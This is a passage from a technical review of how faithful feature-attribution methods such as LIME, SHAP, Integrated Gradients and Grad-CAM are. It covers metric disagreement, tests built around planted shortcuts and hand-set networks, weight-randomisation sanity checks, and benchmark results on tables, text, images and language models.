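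Rong and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency in image tests to errors such as the leak through the mask, and they show that correcting the leak brings the rankings closer together. If they are right, better metrics should eventually agree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue instead that the main metrics measure different things, so they would disagree even if researchers could calculate them perfectly.

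In one example, a four-feature model outputs 20 for the original input, and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The example compares three attributions, calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the top two features of each.

| Attribution | Infidelity, single removals (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
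| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The metrics disagree, and each attribution scores best on one of them. Removing a feature never raises the model's output, so the disagreement doesn't depend on erratic behaviour by the model.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to try, the response that counts as favourable, and the rule for combining the results. The metrics all compare an explanation with the model's outputs, but they test different claims. Readers can reasonably take a highlighted phrase to mean that its words were necessary, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough, which sufficiency tests. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine which claim it makes.

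The loan model supports their view, since its metrics disagree even without noise or leakage. But choosing the right claim to test doesn't remove the errors that Rong and colleagues found. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their analysis because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation is meant to show in its setting, choosing a metric that tests whether it does, and publishing the reasons for the choice. They try this on a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for explaining why an applicant was refused credit. The procedure groups related columns into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising a form of faithfulness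 correlation that uses KernelSHAP's weights, so the procedure would get the best possible result on that metric by definition.

They conclude that the purpose of a refusal notice is a reason to compare the applicant with a reference applicant near the pass mark, but that it doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to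 check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. A loan applicant with none of the three features scores 0.8 below the lender's comparison applicant, who has all three. Gaining steady income alone would not raise her score, and neither would low debt alone, so a notice based on single corrections would list her short credit history as the only reason. But income and debt together account for 0.5 of the 0.8 difference.

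## Tests where the right answer is known

Masking tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary model uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose workings they know and checking the attributions against those workings. The 2016 LIME paper did so on a small scale, with classifiers that used at most ten words per review. In later tests, researchers have set a network's weights by hand, trained models on data with only one useful cue, or scrambled a trained model to see whether its attributions change.

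### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, first showed why designing the data isn't enough to establish which features a network uses. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the class, and it reached 100% accuracy. It was still right every time when shown only the edge object, but with only the central object it did no better than guessing, at 50%. An attribution that ignored the centre would therefore have been correct, but a test based on the design of the data would have marked it wrong.

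They therefore set the weights by hand. In their main setup, each image contains several coloured patches on a plain background, and the network outputs the patch colour that covers the most pixels. To detect orange, for example, three parts of the network check a pixel's red, green and blue values respectively, and each outputs 1 if its value matches orange. The next unit adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with 0, so it outputs 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Every patch pixel matters equally. Pixels of the colour being explained raise the output, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it.

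Zhang and colleagues compare an attribution with this known answer using two measures:

precision = (total absolute score of the features the model uses)/(total absolute score of all features)

recall = average absolute score of the features the model uses, after rescaling the scores to lie between −1 and 1

The test combines precision and recall into an F1 score and counts 0.5 or more as a pass. Suppose an explainer gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3 to the three loan applicant features that the model uses, and 0.2 to savings, which the model ignores. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.89 if we divide the scores by the largest, and its F1 score is 0.84. Without the error on savings, the F1 score would be 0.94 rather than 1, because this recall formula penalises unequal scores. That suits the colour network, whose patch pixels all matter equally, but not most other models.

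| Explainer | Setting | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Felzenszwalb superpixels | Fail |
| LIME | Quickshift superpixels | Pass, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | SAM superpixels | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | True background colour as baseline | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative scores alone | Fail |
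| Grad-CAM | Positive contributions only | Pass |

LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into superpixels. It did better with SAM (Segment Anything), a neural network that outlines objects, than with Felzenszwalb, an older algorithm. The patches had uniform colours, so a good algorithm could outline exactly what the network used. In a photograph, a network might rely on a texture or a shadow that doesn't follow the outline of any object, so SAM's advantage may not carry over. By default, LIME fills hidden superpixels with their average colour, which would have left these patches unchanged, so the experiment presumably used a different fill.

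Integrated Gradients failed because the common default baseline is pure black, whereas the true background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel), a difference that a person would barely notice. Occlusion was similarly sensitive. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check the masking tests. They built one version that ignored unfamiliar colours and another that responded to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They compared each test's ranking of the explainers with the ranking based on the known answer. For the insertion test, the rank correlation was 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.02 when it didn't. For the deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. These results support the off-distribution objection.

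### Data with only one useful cue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues (including Ribeiro, the LIME paper's first author) labelled photographs of two similar bird species at random, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered every image with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, and trained networks on the images in the ordinary way. A network that does well on new images must be using the alteration.

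In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blur, pixel noise, brightness changes and hue changes. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. In these networks, nearly all of the total absolute attribution score should have fallen inside the region where the alteration could appear. None of the five explainers tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the score in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

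This measure heavily penalizes noisy maps. If a watermark covers 1% of an image and each of its pixels scores 100 times as much as every other pixel, only about half the total score falls on the watermark, even though anyone looking at the map would see it at once. But noise doesn't explain all the failures. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, so the share of the score on the alteration should have risen. It clearly rose only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding more visible watermarks, which is unhelpful because users most need help with cues they can't see.

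The explainers were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. A network can learn that a missing watermark indicates the other class, in which case the correct attribution for an unmarked image highlights the corner where the watermark would have been. LIME tests an image by hiding parts of it, so it can't add a missing watermark.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with one attention layer classified over 97% of new reviews correctly, so it must have used these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. One reason may be that the attention weights applied to vectors that already combined each word with its context, so a neighbouring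 word's vector could also carry information about the article. Whatever the reason, a user who treated the weights as attributions would have missed the cue. The text experiments didn't include LIME or SHAP.

The random labels are an important improvement on earlier designs. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) combined specially made images with pairs of models and found that some explainers were more likely than others to assign importance to features that didn't matter. Zhou and colleagues object that when both the background and the foreground predict the label, a network can rely on the background alone, so an explainer that assigns no importance to the foreground may be correct.

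### Scrambling the weights

A weaker test applies to any trained network. If replacing the network's weights with random numbers leaves an attribution unchanged, the attribution can't depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized image networks one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, so its attributions should have differed from those of a properly trained network.

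The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, however much of the network was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A person who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could easily mistake it for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

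With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the scores changed almost immediately. The loan model shows how this can happen. For an applicant with steady income and low debt but no credit history, gradient times input gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If scrambling changes the joint term from 0.5 to −0.2, the scores become −0.2, −0.2 and 0. This reverses the signed ranking, but the ranking by absolute value stays the same because credit history scores 0 whatever its weight. A map of only absolute values therefore mostly shows which parts of the input are nonzero.

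Two later papers question how to interpret a failure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail because of the images chosen. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps for the two may then be correct. They designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random one. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the network had to identify either the digit or the shape. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and looked different for random ones.

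The method therefore depends on the model to some extent. But Yona and Greenfeld support this with example images, not measurements over many images, and a user with ordinary photographs still can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that a carefully designed version of the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good explainers from bad ones.

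Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explainers by how much their maps change when the model's weights are scrambled. The change is often measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends partly on how closely two maps vary together. Two maps of unrelated noise have an SSIM near zero, so an explainer that ignored the model and produced new noise each time would score almost perfectly. This favours the plain gradient, which is noisy in deep networks. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and LRP did much better than the gradient in a test that blurred the highest-scoring patches, although guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient in the scrambling test.

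Scrambling also changes the network less than one might expect. Many networks have skip connections, which copy information past a layer, so randomizing that layer leaves the copied information intact. In ResNet-34, a standard image network, the class scores before and after randomizing one layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful attribution should also have stayed similar. Even without skip connections, strongly active units tend to contribute most to the layers above them. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights, according to Binder and colleagues' theorem.

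They conclude that the test can show only whether scrambling affects an explanation at all, and that it can't rank two explainers that both pass. It is still useful as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier designed to be interpretable and reported large changes in the classifier's maps when the weights were random.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

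In the husky study, the researchers knew about the snow and chose pictures that would expose it. Developers checking a new model usually don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one data set, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty.

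To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% moved to the shortcut's class, they called it a shortcut model. If fewer than 10% did so for every shortcut and class, they called it a normal model. They then made three comparisons, using the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation:

- Known shortcut: whether a shortcut model's map highlights the shortcut when it is present.
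- Unknown shortcut: whether the two models' maps differ on images without the shortcut.
- False alarm: whether a normal model's map also highlights the shortcut when it is present.

The methods could detect a tag or stripes if the user knew to test for them, but they were less effective with the blurred background. When the images didn't contain the shortcut, the maps gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong. The methods also highlighted tags that the normal model didn't use, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it, though it is a reason to test the model with and without the tag.

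The second comparison is particularly hard because no attribution can highlight a tag that isn't in the image, though a developer who looked through the training data would eventually see tagged images. The accompanying experiment with people avoids this objection. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions.

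None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the shortcuts. In the informed group, only concept activation helped, and only with visible shortcuts. This method measures how strongly a model responds to an idea the user specifies in advance. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in this experiment, so the result may not apply to LIME or SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explainers on unknown shortcuts and argues that some explainers may be able to detect them.

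Shortcuts that are words may be easier to check than blurred backgrounds. The workers in the newsgroup experiment deleted header words such as "Posting" without knowing which words were at fault. But a text shortcut can also be an ordinary word, like the grammatical articles in the beer reviews. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bastings and others of planted text shortcuts found that the best explainer depended on the task and the shortcut.

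### Predicting what the model will do

Another test measures whether people predict a model's outputs better after seeing explanations. Researchers know the right answer because they can run the model. In the loan model, a person could use the occlusion scores, but not the Shapley values, to correctly predict the effect of losing steady income.

Hase and Bansal ran such a study in 2020 with classifiers for film reviews and census records. In one test, participants predicted the model's output for new inputs before and after studying examples with explanations. The new inputs came without explanations because these could have given away the answer. In the other, participants saw an input, its output and an explanation, then predicted the output for a changed version of the input. The study covered LIME, three other kinds of explanation and a combination of all four.

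LIME clearly helped with the tables but not with the reviews. A method that showed similar training examples helped people predict the effect of changes. Most other combinations of method and data showed no clear benefit. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings, such as the user tests of GLIME. For images, Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and others, in which attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

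Results on prediction tests depend on both the explanation and the person reading it. A faithful attribution can fail because people misread it, or because a short list of scores may not contain enough information to predict what a complicated model will do. The tests are therefore better for judging whether an explanation is useful than whether it is faithful.

### Interventions and equally good models

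Researchers can also change parts inside a model and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as thousands of units meant to be easier to interpret. They trained a small neural classifier to recognise positive film reviews from 116 of these units and scored each unit with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed the units one by one inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

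The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None reliably predicted whether a unit pushed the output up or down. Agreement between explainers is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. However, the attributions explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. A unit can matter to one and not the other, so the explainers may still have described the classifier well despite the low correlations.

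They also edited sentences so that the source of each change was known. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the affected units from others with an ROC-AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it scored 0.52, close to chance. This resembles the difficulty with missing watermarks, though adding a clause is also a larger change than deleting one word.

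In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on tabular models of nearly equal accuracy. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then shifted one feature at a time and checked whether the predictions changed as the attributions implied. The table shows how often the predictions failed to change that way.

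| What should happen | House prices: SHAP | House prices: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature has more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Features with scores near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The top feature usually had more influence than the bottom one, but the sizes of the scores poorly predicted the sizes of the effects. Some of these violations are not errors, since Shapley values aren't meant to measure the effect of changing one feature alone. Spieker and colleagues also say a violation is a reason to investigate, not proof that the explainer has failed.

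The two explainers differed more when they were used to compare models. On the same input, SHAP named different top features for 10% to 12% of pairs of models, while LIME did so for only 3% of pairs on house prices and almost none on wine. When SHAP's top features differed, the models' responses did not support the difference in 66% to 76% of cases. LIME's consistency isn't necessarily a strength either, because its samples for tables change most columns at once, so its scores may mainly reflect broad trends that every accurate model has learned. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models.

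### From built models to ordinary ones

Zhang and colleagues claim only that their test can expose an unreliable explainer. One failure disproves a claim that an explainer works on every network of a given type, but passing on a colour-counting network doesn't show that it will work on a trained one. They found similar behaviour in VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet. Changing the baseline made Integrated Gradients highlight different objects, and DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Nobody knows the correct attribution for those photographs, so the similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explainers are unreliable there too. Their tests didn't cover transformers, text or tables.

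Models built for these tests usually rely on a cue completely or not at all, whereas ordinary models combine many partly useful cues. Zhou and colleagues studied the cases in between by keeping a proportion r of the bird labels correct and flipping the rest, so that a network could use both the birds and the alteration. If r is 0.8, a network can reach at most 80% accuracy from the birds alone and 100% from the alteration alone, compared with 50% by guessing. Using the Shapley formula to split the gain in accuracy between the two cues gives the alteration at least 70% of the credit, or 1.5 − r in general. Any share from 70% to 100% could be right, depending on what the network learned. Partial cues make the test more realistic but its answer less definite. Even so, many of the attributions fell outside the permitted range.

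Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen explainer before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that is forced to use a known cue and checking that the explainer finds it. A lender could randomize the approvals in a copy of its records, make one column match them, retrain its model on the copy and see whether that column ranks first. This would test the explainer on the lender's own kind of data and model, with the baseline or kernel width the lender plans to use. But it wouldn't show whether the explainer would reveal kinds of shortcut that the lender didn't think to plant.

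## Which explainers score best on tables, text and images

No explainer scores best on every type of data. The top scorer often changes between two versions of the same network, or between two metrics on one network. These results come from benchmarks that run several explainers on ordinary trained models and score them, mostly by masking parts of the input and measuring how the model's output changes. Tests that use planted shortcuts or hand-set weights have a known answer, but they only cover unusual models.

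### Tables

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) compared six explainers and a random baseline on seven real data sets and one artificial one in *OpenXAI*. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each and explained up to 1,000 test rows. The table shows the logistic regression results for credit records (the HELOC data set) and census incomes. Feature agreement is the share of the top-k features that match a reference answer.

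| Explainer | Credit: feature agreement | Credit: PGI | Income: feature agreement | Income: PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.076 | 1.00 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.126 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.359 | 0.062 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.363 | 0.062 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.188 | 0.043 |

SHAP did little better than random scores, but it may still have been right about the model. The reference answer appears to be the model's coefficients, since the gradient is proportional to them and matched the reference perfectly. SHAP's score for a feature also depends on how far the applicant's value is from average. Suppose two features have coefficients of 2 and 1, and an applicant is exactly average on the first but three units above average on the second. SHAP gives them scores of 0 and 3, so it ranks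 the second feature higher even though the first has the larger coefficient. PGI also favors explanations that follow the coefficients, because adding equal noise to two features changes the output in proportion to their coefficients, whatever the applicant's values are.

The Integrated Gradients result also calls for caution, because the benchmark's version evidently left out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline, the standard method would rank a logistic regression's features in the same order as gradient times input, but the two scored very differently.

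Across all data sets and both types of model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME had the best average PGI. The order was different for stability, which was measured on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. On logistic regressions, Integrated Gradients averaged about 2, the gradient and gradient times input between 3 and 4.5, and LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the random baseline roughly 10 to 15. The last four all involve random draws, so their attributions can change even when the input barely does. The metric divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so this noise greatly raises the score when the input change is small.

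Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about LIME in a newer benchmark, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (occlusion with the average value as the baseline) on 32 data sets with three types of model: logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees in which each tree corrects the earlier ones). For each data set, they selected up to five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five per class that all three got wrong.

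The table gives results for the correctly classified rows. Each range covers the averages for ten bands of model accuracy. Selectivity measures how much of the output remains as the top features are removed one at a time, and average sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. The paper reverses the sign of the faithfulness estimate, but in this table higher is better.

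| Metric | Good values | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation leads on the faithfulness estimate largely because the metric repeats feature ablation's own calculation, as Pereira and colleagues point out. Selectivity is a fairer comparison, and the three explainers scored nearly the same on it. Feature ablation did best in nine of the ten bands, but never beat LIME by more than 0.02. LIME did better than KernelSHAP in eight bands, although LIME's faithfulness estimate was much lower.

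The settings may explain LIME's odd combination of low faithfulness and high stability. Pereira and colleagues used a kernel width of 0.1, whereas the LIME package's default for 20 columns is about 3.4. The two widths aren't exactly comparable, because this version of LIME adds random noise to the values instead of switching ranges. But if the narrow kernel gave most samples almost no weight, the ridge penalty would have pushed the scores towards 0, and scores near 0 can't change much. Pereira and colleagues limit their criticism of LIME to the kernel settings they tested.

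KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage because it used 200 samples per explanation, while the data sets had 93 columns on average and one had 1,776. When the columns outnumber these samples, the regression can't determine all the scores, so some of the instability must be sampling error. TreeSHAP would have avoided this error for the random forests and XGBoost.

New methods often do well in the papers that introduce them. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) describes an explainer that generates 50 altered inputs that change the model's decision and 50 that don't, then ranks each feature by how little its values overlap between the two groups. The paper reports better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than existing explainers, including SHAP and LIME, but two medical data sets with one model each are a narrow basis for a general ranking. The importance scores also varied noticeably between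 repeated calculations for a single patient.

### M4: the same metrics for text and images

For text, the main early comparison was *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), by Pepa Atanasova and others. It scored explainers across three tasks and three types of model on faithfulness, agreement with words that people had marked, and other properties. According to Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), the study's main finding was that gradient-based methods performed best across the tasks and models.

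Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4* (2023), tested whether rankings carry over between models and between text and images. For images, they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks: five convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them like words. For text, they used film reviews and five language models related to BERT. They scored explainers with five metrics. Two were infidelity and MoRF, which is another name for AOPC. The other three were:

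- ABPC: the average gap between removing the lowest-scoring features first and removing the highest-scoring ones first.
- PScore: the similarity between the attribution for one model and the average attribution for several models on the same input.
- SynScore: how well the attribution picks out artificial patches that reversed an image's label during training.

PScore is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. If one network relies on snow to recognise wolves and the others rely on the animal, a correct attribution for the first network will differ from the average and get a low score.

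On ResNet-50, each of the three explainers came first on at least one metric:

| Explainer | MoRF (high is good) | ABPC (high) | PScore (high) | Infidelity (low) | SynScore (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

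ABPC clearly separated Grad-CAM from random scores, but MoRF hardly did. Removing parts of an image at random also damages it, and ABPC cancels out much of this damage by comparing two orders of removal. Across all pairs of model and explainer, MoRF had a correlation of only 0.29 with ABPC and almost none with PScore.

Li and colleagues ranked the explainers for each model by standardising each metric and adding up the results, with the sign of infidelity reversed. Standardising expresses each score as its distance from the explainers' average in standard deviations, so it can turn a trivial difference into a large one. Grad-CAM ranked first on ResNet-50 with a total of 1.2, against −0.54 for Integrated Gradients and −0.67 for SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad would have ranked first without SynScore. All three explainers had almost perfect SynScores, yet a gap of 0.002 between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad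 added about 1.2 to Grad-CAM's total and took about 1.2 from SmoothGrad's.

The rankings also changed within families of networks. Integrated Gradients came first on the older VGG16 and on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which are deeper versions of ResNet-50. SmoothGrad narrowly won on MobileNet-V3, a network designed for phones.

BT, a method that approximates how a transformer combines information from its tokens, scored highest on all four vision transformers. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had negative totals on three of these networks and slightly positive totals on the largest. Three of the researchers behind BT also worked on M4, which is a possible conflict of interest.

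BT lost its lead on text, where it came first only on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Integrated Gradients came first on BERT-base and RoBERTa, and LIME on BERT-large and ERNIE 2.0. LIME had the highest average total over the five models at 1.3, followed by Integrated Gradients at 1.1 and the better of BT's two versions at 1.0. SmoothGrad came last on every model. Li and colleagues suspect that the amount of noise it adds to word embeddings is hard to set well.

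The researchers acknowledge that LIME had an advantage on MoRF and ABPC, because it learns from masked text and both metrics also mask text. They add that it was also among the best on the other metrics. They left LIME out of the image rankings because it scores superpixels, which would have made the comparison unfair. They didn't test Shapley methods at all.

The film-review results also conflict with later results from You and colleagues, in which Integrated Gradients did badly on BERT. The model family and task were the same, so differences in baselines, training or metrics can apparently move an explainer from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

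### Language models that write answers

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compared five explainers on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, two families of open models. The explainers scored whole sentences of the prompt:

- Sentence removal replaces one sentence at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.
- Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures the shift in the probabilities of all possible next words.
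- ReAGent replaces the sentence with text predicted by another language model.
- Integrated Gradients uses 20 steps from the baseline to the input.
- Attention × IG multiplies the Integrated Gradients scores by attention weights.

One data set contained arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. The deletion score is the area under the deletion curve when whole sentences are deleted. Coverage measures how well the attribution matches the relevant sentences. A relevant sentence counts as covered if it receives 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share of the credit, which is 12.5% to 37.5% when there are four relevant sentences.

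| Explainer | Llama 3 8B: deletion (low is good) | Llama 3 8B: coverage (high) | Qwen 3 8B: deletion (low) | Qwen 3 8B: coverage (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context length probing | 0.238 | 0.441 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.309 | 0.202 | 0.250 |
| Sentence removal | 0.285 | 0.262 | 0.195 | 0.230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.160 | 0.204 | 0.582 |
| Attention × IG | 0.429 | 0.148 | 0.223 | 0.406 |

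Integrated Gradients had the best coverage on Qwen but nearly the worst deletion score, and it did badly on both measures on Llama. The coverage figures come from 250 problems for the two gradient methods and 500 for the others.

Neither metric shows conclusively which explainer is most faithful. The deletion test replaces sentences with a marker that normally ends a text, which gives sentence removal and context length probing an advantage because they use the same marker. Coverage assumes that the model gives every relevant sentence similar weight, but a model might reach the right answer from a few of them. Even so, context length probing also had the best deletion scores on the two question-answering and fact-listing tasks, where Walker and Ewetz tested both 8B models on 500 examples each.

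The paper introduces CAGE, which can be added to any of the five explainers. It passes credit back through the sentences the model has already written, instead of scoring only the direct effect of the prompt. CAGE improved all 80 deletion scores in the paper's main results and 17 of 20 coverage scores. Walker and Ewetz chose tasks with several steps because CAGE makes no difference when the answer is a single sentence. Adding CAGE also changed the ranking of the original explainers. On the arithmetic problems with the smallest Llama model, ReAGent moved from fourth to first on deletion.

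### Models that combine images and text

Yuan and colleagues compared their explainer, VTRACE, with seven existing ones on Qwen3-VL-8B. On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at a picture, VTRACE had a deletion score of 0.352 for image patches alone (lower is better), compared with 0.384 for AttnLRP and 0.394 for FlashTrace, which traces credit through the model's written reasoning. When they ranked words and patches together, VTRACE scored 0.180, and FlashTrace did better than AttnLRP, with 0.204 against 0.219.

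ReAGent did worst in the combined ranking, at 0.325, although it had beaten Integrated Gradients on Llama and Qwen text models. It replaced whole sentences in those text tests but scored individual tokens and patches in the combined ranking. Removing one patch may change little when its neighbours show the same object.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that classifies pairs of inputs, such as film posters with plot summaries or tweets with pictures. Kim and colleagues needed an existing explainer to find the model's most important words and patches. They chose attention rollout weighted by gradients because it gave the most faithful results when they masked the top features, and they had no new attribution method to promote in that comparison. But in M4, GA, which also weights attention by gradients,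 came last on two of the four vision transformers, so success on one transformer is weak evidence about another.

### Differences between groups of inputs

An explainer can do much worse on some inputs than its average score suggests. Dhaini and colleagues tested six explainers, including LIME and SHAP, on four BERT-type models and GPT-2. One data set had 1,610 pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Each explainer showed significant gaps between the male and female versions in some settings, and gaps appeared on all seven metrics of faithfulness, complexity and robustness.

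The gaps remained when the researchers trained models only on unbiased data, so the researchers attribute the gaps mainly to the explainers. This isn't certain, because the task was to identify the gender in the sentence, so the two versions had different correct answers. A model may process them differently even if its training data are balanced. Agarwal and colleagues also found gaps on tables. For the logistic regression on census incomes, the difference in PGU between men and women was most noticeable for gradient times input and SHAP.

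### Computing cost

Which explainer needs the least computation depends on the number of features. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 altered inputs per explanation, far fewer than the LIME package's default. Feature ablation needs only 21 model calls for a table with 20 columns, but 1,777 for one with 1,776.

Sentence-level explanations reduce the computation needed to explain language models. In Walker and Ewetz's fact-listing task, the prompt contained nine facts, so sentence removal needed nine altered prompts. Integrated Gradients needed 20 forward and backward passes for each output it explained. For long inputs, memory can matter more than the number of model calls, as it did for AttnLRP in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

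Testing an explanation can take more computation than producing it. Pereira and colleagues measured sensitivity with 20 slightly altered copies of each row, which required 20 more explanations. For LIME, that meant 4,000 more altered inputs. In M4, ABPC takes tens of model calls per image, and PScore requires several other trained models.

### Comparing the results

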